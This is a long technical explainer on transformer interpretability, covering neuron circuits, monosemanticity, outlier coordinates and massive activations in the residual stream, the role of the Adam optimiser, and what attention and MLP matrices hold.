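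Damai Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2022. They gave the language model BERT factual sentences with a word missing, scored each neuron's contribution to the right answer, and called the highest-scoring neurons "knowledge neurons". The more active these neurons were, the more likely BERT was to express the fact, which encouraged attempts to edit facts in MLP weights. In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues found that the same editing methods also change how models handle certain grammatical patterns. They concluded that MLP weights may store complex patterns, but that these don't amount to knowledge. A neuron that raises the score of "Paris" may also contribute to many sentences unrelated to the capital of France.

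Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from features instead of facts. An ordinary probe uses all the activations in a layer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a feature depends on one neuron or thousands. The team used sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature, and raising k shows how much other neurons improve the prediction. They probed for more than 100 features, such as the language of a passage or a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

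In early layers, many features required a combination of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Judging by the weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers seemed to use much more superposition than the rest. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as whether it is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer features, and many hardly changed.

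A sparse probe can only distinguish the kinds of text in its dataset. If the dataset contains only politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. A neuron that responds to nearly every text with a given label, but also to many texts without it, may be polysemantic, or it may represent one feature that is broader than the label. Gurnee and colleagues said their methods could not support conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

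### How many neurons does a task need?

Sparse probes measure what one can decode from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model's answer depends on. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence. In the simplest, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The other three add a relative clause or another noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have". The team paired each sentence with a counterfactual version that switches the subject between singular and plural. They used 300 pairs of each type to choose neurons and 40 to test the choice.

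They looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that accounts for the behaviour. A node is one neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. Let m be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over sentences. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(∅) for its value when every node is set to its average activation, m(C) for its value when only the nodes outside circuit C are set to their averages, and m(M∖C) for its value when only the nodes in C are. Then

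faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing it should leave none of the behaviour. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every node ablated. If m is 3.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9, and if m is 0.4 with the circuit removed, its completeness is 0.1. A circuit can have good faithfulness but poor completeness when neurons outside it carry the same information.

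Arora and colleagues estimated each node's effect on m with an attribution score and built circuits from the highest-scoring nodes. Circuits made of neurons (MLP activations) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had used the output coordinates to stand for neurons, so part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from comparing them with axes that have no special role in the architecture.

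SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons until the team changed the attribution method. The first method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in the counterfactual sentence to its value in the original. It measures how sensitive m is to the neuron at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. This took 10 backward passes through the model, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

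The replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. It treats the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants. In Llama's gated neurons, σ(g·x) equals g·x times a factor s between 0 and 1. Holding s constant leaves a = s(g·x)(u·x), which quadruples when x doubles. The gradient times the input is then 2a, so each gated layer would double the credit that passes through it. RelP halves the gradient at this product so that the credit adds up correctly. These changes affect only the scores, and the team tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

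With RelP, about 200 nodes gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were about as efficient as SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has 458,752 neurons at every token position. The SAE circuits could also include a node for the SAE's reconstruction error, which no one can interpret and which neuron circuits don't have. Neurons also did well when chosen without counterfactual sentences. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and competitive with SAE circuits.

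### Steering the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written from texts that activate each neuron, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

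The team tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling just one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. A single neuron can thus have a large and understandable effect on an answer. But the team chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions, so these neurons may not be typical of the 257.

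The name of that neuron, L23/N8079−, ends in a minus sign because it plays this role when its activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show why the sign matters. When g·x is large and positive, the activation is approximately

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((u + g)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

If u and g have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, inputs along u + g produce the largest positive activations, and inputs along g − u produce the most negative ones. The neuron adds its write direction for the first kind of input and subtracts it for the second, so even a very clean gated neuron can have two meanings, one for each sign.

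### Why a small circuit doesn't show single meanings

Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects, chemical formulas and football scores. The agreement sentences contain only the first of these, so the neuron acts as a plural detector throughout the test. Its other meanings don't affect faithfulness or completeness. We should even expect small circuits under superposition, which works best when features that share neurons rarely occur together. A narrow set of sentences activates few features, so few conflicts between them appear.

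The neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits often look less clean outside the task. In one type of sentence, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun responds negatively to plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less tidy and seem to come from Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "they can". The team also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many positions.

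Subject-verb agreement may need only a few features. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used SAEs to study agreement in Pythia-70M. Removing plural features from a subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them made it produce plural verbs. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If agreement depends mainly on whether a plural marker is present, a small circuit is less surprising than it would be for a harder task.

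*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested neuron circuits on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the circuit was the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. Li and Subramani measured the share of each example's circuit that recurred in at least half of the examples, then ablated those recurring units. The table gives the results for a variant of Integrated Gradients and for RelP, in that order.

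| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The last column compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other tasks. The few neurons that recur are much more specific to their task than heads or layers are, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for another. Ten percent of the neurons is tens of thousands, many of which probably have little effect, so the low overlap may partly be noise. Overlap remained low at 1%, though that is still thousands of neurons. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

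These results support using neurons to study a particular behaviour, but they also show that it is risky to generalise from one set of similar sentences to a neuron's role in the whole model.

### How many neurons have a single meaning?

No one has a reliable count of how many neurons have a single meaning, partly because it is hard to say what a single meaning is. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama that contributes to addition mainly when the sum ends in 7. Its automatic description, based on ordinary text, mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of American presidents. One could count these as two meanings or as one, "a number ending in 7".

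*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a similar problem with words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both the river and the financial sense may seem to mix two concepts when it only detects the word. In the 12-layer models studied, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer clearly distinguished between the senses of a word. A measure that treats a neuron's response to several senses of one word as evidence of superposition will therefore overstate superposition.

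Comparing separately trained models avoids having to define each meaning. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens of the same text. They matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart. In models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the matched share is about 40% as large. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

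Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons became more selective in larger models. They measured selectivity by the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary, as Avrahamy and colleagues did. The kurtosis of other neurons stayed near the value expected for unfocused effects. In one test, a matched neuron identified JavaScript functions among code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection. These results don't show that matched neurons have one meaning over all text, because the kurtosis measurement covers only output weights and the JavaScript test covers only code.

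Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. In their model, the feature ranked r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The total budget for isolating features is proportional to the number of neurons, N, and isolating a feature further has diminishing returns. The best allocation isolates the most important features and leaves the rest in superposition. The number of isolated features then grows as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.6 would imply a β of about 1.7. The model fits the trend, but the researchers didn't measure β separately.

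*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It sampled 1,000 random neurons from models of different sizes and found less monosemanticity in the larger ones. Both results can be true, because the average random neuron can become less selective if selective neurons become more selective but make up a smaller share of the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski replied most directly to Arora and colleagues, asking whether transcoders find anything that neurons don't. They looked for transcoder features whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, such features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Matches were rare in early layers, consistent with the sparse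 probing results.

Features that matched neurons were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of 32,000 features from different random starts, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and about 7,600 of these matched neurons. But the share of matches depends on the training method. In some transcoders, features that didn't match a neuron had barely moved from their random starting values. When training started from neuron directions instead, the share of features whose read direction at least loosely matched a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. The matches are good evidence that many neurons are useful units, but they can't be used to count the features in the model.

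People who read only a neuron's top examples tend to overestimate how specific it is. In an automated test of how easily a unit's activating texts can be distinguished, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when only their strongest activations counted, but noticeably worse when the test covered the full range. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the matching transcoder features were active only about a third as often as their neurons, so they seem to capture part of each neuron's activity. Weak activations are harder to interpret, but they still add the neuron's write direction to the residual stream.

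Neurons were particularly bad at representing specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best-matching neuron and the best-matching transcoder feature and checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. Sparse probes had not revealed this difference, because neurons could predict the phrases almost perfectly without being specific to them. Gemma 3 4B also used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour.

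These comparisons mostly used dense models, which run every neuron for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more neurons for the same amount of computation. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons passed the phrase test for 20.1% of phrases.

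## Do features line up with single coordinates of the residual stream?

If each feature had its own coordinate of the residual stream, the weights for that feature would lie in one column of each reading matrix and one row of each writing matrix. One could then list the features of Llama 3 8B by checking its 4,096 residual stream coordinates one at a time.

The architecture gives almost no reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates. But in most trained models, a few coordinates, also called dimensions or channels, take values tens to thousands of times larger than the rest.

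### The rotation argument

Let R be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Now change the whole model as follows:

- the stream vector x becomes Rx, at every position and depth
- every matrix W that reads the stream becomes WRᵀ
- every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW

A reading matrix now computes (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx, the same result as before, so no query, key, value or neuron changes. A layer that used to add Wa to the stream now adds RWa, so the new stream is Rx + RWa = R(x + Wa), the old stream rotated. The stream starts out rotated because the embedding is a writing matrix, and the token scores stay the same because the unembedding is a reading matrix.

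A suitable R turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) without changing any prediction, so the two models in the four-coordinate example could be the same model in different coordinates.

Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. RMSNorm divides the stream vector by its root mean square (RMS), which rotation doesn't change because it depends only on the vector's length. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the choice of coordinates, but we can fold the gains into the next matrix and then rotate as before. The gains don't affect which functions the model can compute, although they could affect how it trains.

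LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, first subtracts the average of all coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and removes the part of the vector along it, but that direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates. One can also do the subtraction in advance, by removing the average from each column of every writing matrix and from every bias vector. LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm.

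If the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, a feature should point in an arbitrary direction and have about 1/√d of its length along each of the d coordinates. In a stream of width 4,096, that is about 1/64 of its length.

### Ruling out the architecture

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues asked why real models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. The team found similar outliers in a 200-million-parameter model with a residual stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test text.

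They used kurtosis to avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold. A random direction in many dimensions has entries that look like draws from a normal distribution, and so does a sum of such directions. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they were randomly rotated.

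High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are special, but it doesn't show that features in general line up with coordinates. At width 4,096, a single coordinate 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 35, even if the other 4,095 follow a normal distribution.

The team then tested possible causes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that subtracts no mean and has one gain for the whole vector, so that it works the same way however the vector is rotated. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it could be useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss.

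In their most informative experiment, they trained models with fixed rotations between the layers and the stream. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers still appeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers stored their weights. In a second model, each read and each write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original. A transformer therefore doesn't need special coordinates to train well, and outliers seem to build up when many layers store their weights in the same coordinates.

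The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, was responsible, but they did not test this directly.

### How Adam singles out coordinates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. On the first step, m/√v is 1 for both, so Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies entirely along the first axis, Adam moves along that axis, which is (3, 1) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

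Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the consequences on a different symmetry, inside attention heads. Rotating a head's query and key matrices together leaves its attention scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had rotated heads. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices were 56% apart. The rotated pair stayed as close as the perturbed pair when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or with a version of Adam that divides every gradient by the same number.

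This shows that Adam's result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. It doesn't show that Adam creates outliers in the residual stream, because Singh rotated the heads and not the stream.

Two other experiments are more direct. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models were trained to the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam in a GPT-2 model and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp, which also divides by √v but keeps no running average of the gradient itself, gave 70.

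Kaul and colleagues' SGD model predicted text worse than the others, so it may have lacked outliers only because it hadn't learned enough to develop them. They avoided this problem in their next experiment by building an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. Models trained with it performed as well as usual, and together with a change to the attention function it lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

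Adam's coordinates have no advantage for learning either. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) rotated the gradients, choosing new rotations during training, and trained language models 1.3 to 1.35 times faster than with AdamW, the common version of Adam.

### Training without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, applied these findings at a larger scale, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They wanted the model to work well after quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation works badly when one value is far larger than the rest, because the available steps have to cover the whole range.

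They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that works on whole matrices rather than single weights, and gave each normalisation step one gain for all coordinates. They kept Adam only for the embedding and unembedding, where Muon is slow, and added a learned matrix next to each to spread any outliers across the coordinates.

In comparison runs of 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 0.04 with all three changes. Muon alone was not enough to bring it near zero, and incomplete combinations of the changes gave values from about 67 to 1,575. The model with all three changes averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model. When weights, activations, and stored keys and values were all in 4 bits, it averaged 37.5, against 26.8 for the Adam model.

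The stream can have an unusually large direction even when its kurtosis is low. A component of length 1,000 along one coordinate becomes about 16 per coordinate when spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, and kurtosis won't detect it. In the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, the same activations had a kurtosis near 3 in one set of coordinates and a far higher kurtosis in another. So these results explain why outliers lie on coordinates better than they explain why anything in the stream gets so large.

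### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Some coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, have large values at most tokens. Massive activations are far larger values that appear at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, required a value to be above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. A model typically has fewer than ten by that definition, although researchers use lower thresholds for small models.

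In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in four large models. They also looked for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | first token | above 1,000, at coordinates 1423 and 1806 | coordinate 1423 |
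| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | weak | none; the largest value is 38.5 | coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | none on real tokens | none | yes |

Qwen3-Next has a gate that can reduce the output of attention, and GPT-OSS has a learned stand-in for the sink token. Both designs removed massive activations but left outlier dimensions, so the two probably have different causes.

Massive activations can appear right after the first layer, stay roughly constant through the middle layers, and shrink in the last few, according to the account of Sun's work in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They occur mostly at the first token, full stops and line breaks. Because the residual stream is additive, one early layer can account for the whole pattern.

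### The weights that produce them

Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were attached to the outlier coordinates. For example, if coordinate i has outliers, row i of the attention output and MLP down matrices contains unusually large weights.

Qiu and colleagues trace the large values in models with SwiGLU to the MLP layer, where the product in a gated neuron can become very large and the down matrix amplifies it further. When they replaced the gate's activation function with one that can't exceed 1, the largest activation in a 2-billion-parameter model fell from about 6,000 to 1,300.

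A massive activation can come mostly from a single weight. Mengxia Yu and colleagues called such a weight, which is an entry of a down matrix and usually in an early layer, a "super weight". For example, a weight of 2 multiplied by a neuron activation of 500 would add 1,000 to a coordinate. The same weight has no effect at tokens where the neuron is inactive. Removing this one weight can leave a model unable to write coherent text.

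### How they grow in training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed these coordinates through training. Which coordinates become large depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410M from different random starts had no coordinate in common among their top three. We would expect this with Adam, because it applies the same update rule to every coordinate.

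Which coordinates end up largest is settled early in a training run. In Pythia-410M, the three that were largest at the end of training had led since about step 4,000 of 143,000. Other large coordinates then shrank until a factor of about 17 separated the leading three from the next largest.

The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. When McClendon and colleagues turned it off near the peak, activations across the stream kept growing instead of declining as they did with weight decay. The peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak.

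They also found that Adam's division by √v keeps the large weights from shrinking under this pull. The gradients that maintain these weights are about 100 times too weak to balance the decay on their own. But a weight whose gradient is 0.0001 at every step has an m/√v of about 1, the same as a weight whose gradient is always 1, so a weak but steady gradient is enough to keep a weight large. Why these particular coordinates end up with large weights is still unexplained.

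### What happens when they are removed

Fahradyan and colleagues set the six largest activations in Pythia-160M to zero, and the model's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations lowered it only to 40.6%. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones made no difference.

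Sun's group found the same kind of damage, but performance hardly changed when they instead set each massive activation to its average over many texts. The model depended on these activations being large, but made little use of how they varied from text to text. A massive activation therefore works like a bias, a constant that the layer adds to every input.

Normalisation explains part of the damage from zeroing a very large coordinate. Take a stream vector of width 4,096 whose coordinates typically have size 1. Its RMS is 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged, apart from the gains. If one coordinate is 100, the RMS rises to 1.86 and the others shrink to 0.54. If it is 1,000, the RMS is 15.7 and the others shrink to 0.064. Setting that coordinate to zero makes the others about 16 times larger after normalisation, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

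At the first token, this shrinking leaves a normalised vector that is almost entirely the massive coordinate, so the token's keys are nearly the same in every text. Heads can learn queries that match these keys, which lets them attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to copy from elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions serve to shrink the other coordinates during normalisation, which lets the model control how strongly those coordinates enter a layer. The gains support this, since they can be as low as 0.006 on outlier coordinates, while most are close to 1. In the example with a coordinate of 100, normalisation reduces it to 53.9, and a gain of 0.006 then reduces it to 0.32, less than an ordinary coordinate. The large value therefore rescales the other coordinates but adds little to the layer's input itself.

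They tested this by interfering with training. Capping the stream's values at 100 made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 made the loss slightly worse. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest value from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss substantially, by 0.259. *Understanding and Minimising* (2024) had also proposed a transformer block without the standard normalisation layers to reduce outliers.

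Giving the model another way to control scale worked better. With gates after both attention and normalisation, the largest value was 430 and the loss was lower than in the original model. In a model with about 25 billion parameters, adding the gate after normalisation also raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. These models still used Adam, so Adam's bias toward individual coordinates doesn't produce very large outliers when the architecture offers a better way to control scale.

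Fahradyan and colleagues suggest a different benefit, that massive activations make models more robust. These activations push a neuron's input far from the point where the neuron switches on or off, so small changes to the text's embeddings are less likely to switch it. When an attacker made such changes, the Shakespeare model kept the same prediction 59.4% of the time, but only 2.0% of the time when its four largest activations were set to zero. However, their proof assumes that every neuron gives the large coordinate substantial weight, which gains of 0.006 would make unlikely.

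### Artefact or function?

People who call these values artefacts argue that good models don't need them. They cite the results with OrthoAdam and Muon, as well as two other papers. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters always had outliers in the inputs to their layers, while models trained with a different scaling scheme had none. *S2D* (2026) argues that the leading singular directions of trained matrices are meaningful but that their extreme singular values are mostly a by-product of the optimiser. People who disagree point to the damage caused by removing the outliers.

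Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the version of the artefact view which holds that outliers arise because the stream has to be both a workspace and the place where the final answer builds up. If so, a separate channel for the answer should stay free of outliers. Vemula split the stream into a workspace, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected channel, which only accumulates. A gate controls how much of the workspace each layer adds to the protected channel, and by the end of training the unembedding reads only that channel.

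The table shows the results at 290 million parameters, measured in whichever stream the unembedding reads. The first number compares the largest coordinate with the median. The second compares the leading coordinate's size at the first token with its average size over all tokens.

| Model | Largest coordinate ÷ median | First token ÷ average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
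| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, pushed to accept fewer additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected channel's outlier was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. The pattern was similar in models with 160 million parameters, where the largest coordinate was 13 times the median in the protected channel and 34 times the median in the standard stream. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, because the activations serve a function.

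The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The standard model's outlier was about as large at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so there was no first-token outlier for the protected channel to rebuild. The protected channel's outlier was on the same coordinate as the workspace's, and may have been copied from it, since the channel receives its contents from the workspace through a map that starts as the identity. The model with normalised queries and keys predicted text about equally well with a small outlier that occurred mostly at tokens other than the first. The experiment does show that a separate answer channel isn't enough to remove outliers.

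The wider disagreement is partly about different questions. The ablations show that a finished model depends on its outliers, while Park and colleagues show that a model doesn't have to develop them in the first place.

Attention sinks and outliers can occur separately. Kaul and colleagues changed the attention function so that a head's attention no longer had to add up to 1. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46% to 4%, but outliers remained. In the models of Park and colleagues, attention sinks remained without outliers. So a massive activation is one way to produce a sink, but not the only way. The outliers that Kaul and colleagues still saw may have been mainly outlier dimensions, which also remained in GPT-OSS.

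Training seems to regulate the size of the whole vector more than any single coordinate. When McClendon and colleagues removed a massive activation and continued training, it grew back, and when they made it too large, it shrank. The result was almost the same when they instead enlarged the top 16 coordinates together by an equivalent amount. This may be because the first token affects every later position and so collects gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides these gradients by the vector's RMS, so a large vector keeps them small regardless of its direction.

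The most likely explanation combines both views. A large component is useful for controlling attention and scale, and Adam helps it grow on a single coordinate instead of in a direction spread over many coordinates.

### Do special coordinates carry readable features?

The coordinates that hold massive activations almost certainly do not line up with features. A feature has to vary with the text, and these values hardly do. One can replace them with constants, and in the models of McClendon and colleagues the top three coordinates were the same for ten unrelated passages. Massive activations mark a kind of position, such as the start of the text, but carry very little information about the text's content.

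It is less clear whether features line up with outlier dimensions. These dimensions have large values at nearly all tokens, and their tiny gains suggest that their exact values have little effect on later layers. But a coordinate with a large average can still carry information in its variation around that average. Caples and Neuhaus mention early signs that some sparse autoencoder features line up with outlier coordinates, but they give no details.

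The best evidence on the thousands of ordinary coordinates comes from the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues, which needed about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as neurons. The two counts should have been much closer if features lined up with coordinates. Models trained with a different rotation at every read and write also perform just as well, which suggests that nothing important depends on such an alignment.

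If features lined up with single coordinates, the residual streams of two separately trained models should differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the streams of separately trained Pythia-70M models differ by what looks like a random rotation, judging by its distance from the identity and its eigenvalues. However, a random reordering of 512 coordinates would score almost the same on both, so these measures don't distinguish a reordering from a random rotation. Counting the large entries in each row of the fitted rotation would be a better test.

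Special coordinates can still mislead a search for features elsewhere in the stream. Suppose two stream vectors of width 4,096 both have a value of 100 in the same coordinate, and their other entries are independent random numbers with a typical size of 1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, which would normally suggest closely related content. The same problem affects weights. A row or column with a large norm may belong to a coordinate that mainly controls scale, and folding in a gain of 0.006 can make a seemingly dominant column small.

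## Do query, key, value, output and MLP matrices hold different information?

Whole matrices could differ in what they hold, even though single coordinates are poor places to look for features. A transformer uses each kind of matrix at a different step, so the architecture alone limits what each can contribute. It is harder to measure what training adds, and one of the broadest recent attempts uses a threshold that random matrices also exceed.

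### What each matrix can contribute

A model might continue the text "Marie lives in Lyon. She speaks" with "French". Suppose one attention head carries the necessary information from "Lyon" to "speaks". The query at "speaks" matches the key at "Lyon", so the head attends to "Lyon". The value matrix then extracts part of what the residual stream at "Lyon" contains, such as the country, and the output matrix writes it to the stream at "speaks". An MLP layer at that position could turn the country into its language.

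Let x be the stream at "speaks" and y the stream at "Lyon". Leaving out scaling and position, we have

score = (Qx)·(Ky)

contribution to the stream = attention weight × OVy

Q and K affect only the attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each token. V and O determine what information it moves. These matrices can use the same feature of a word or different ones. For example, K might respond to "this is a city" while V extracts "this is in France".

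Once the attention weights are fixed, the value and output matrices act linearly, so they can't add something to the residual stream only when two features occur together. An MLP layer can, because its activation function is nonlinear. This is one reason researchers who trace facts to particular weights have concentrated on MLP layers.

In the original transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. The model stores these for all earlier tokens while it generates text, which takes a lot of memory. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. One can convert an existing model by averaging the key and value matrices of the heads in each group and then training the model a little longer.

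The four query heads that share a set of keys and values in Llama 3 8B have separate query matrices, so they can search the same keys for different things. Their slices of the output matrix O are also separate, so they can write the same information in different directions. But none can move a feature that the shared value matrix discards. Sharing also makes K and V smaller, at 1,024 by 4,096 instead of 4,096 by 4,096, which affects any comparison between matrices.

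### Counting outliers in 11 models

A weight matrix starts out as random numbers. The singular values of a large random matrix fall in a range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts from the matrix's shape and the variance of its entries. A singular value above this range is therefore a sign of learning. Dewage and colleagues counted these outliers in the attention matrices of 11 models from six families, including BERT, LLaMA and Qwen.

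They estimated the variance from each matrix's own singular values s. If γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter side, then

variance = median(s²) / (1 + γ)

The standard edge for s² is this variance times (1 + √γ)². The table gives the average number of outliers per layer and, in brackets, their share of the matrix's energy. Energy is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared weights.

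| Model | Q | K | V | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 275 (86.5%) | 276 (86.7%) | 268 (82.5%) | 261 (79.7%) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,519 (87.8%) | 1,517 (87.5%) | 1,392 (79.0%) | 1,393 (79.1%) |
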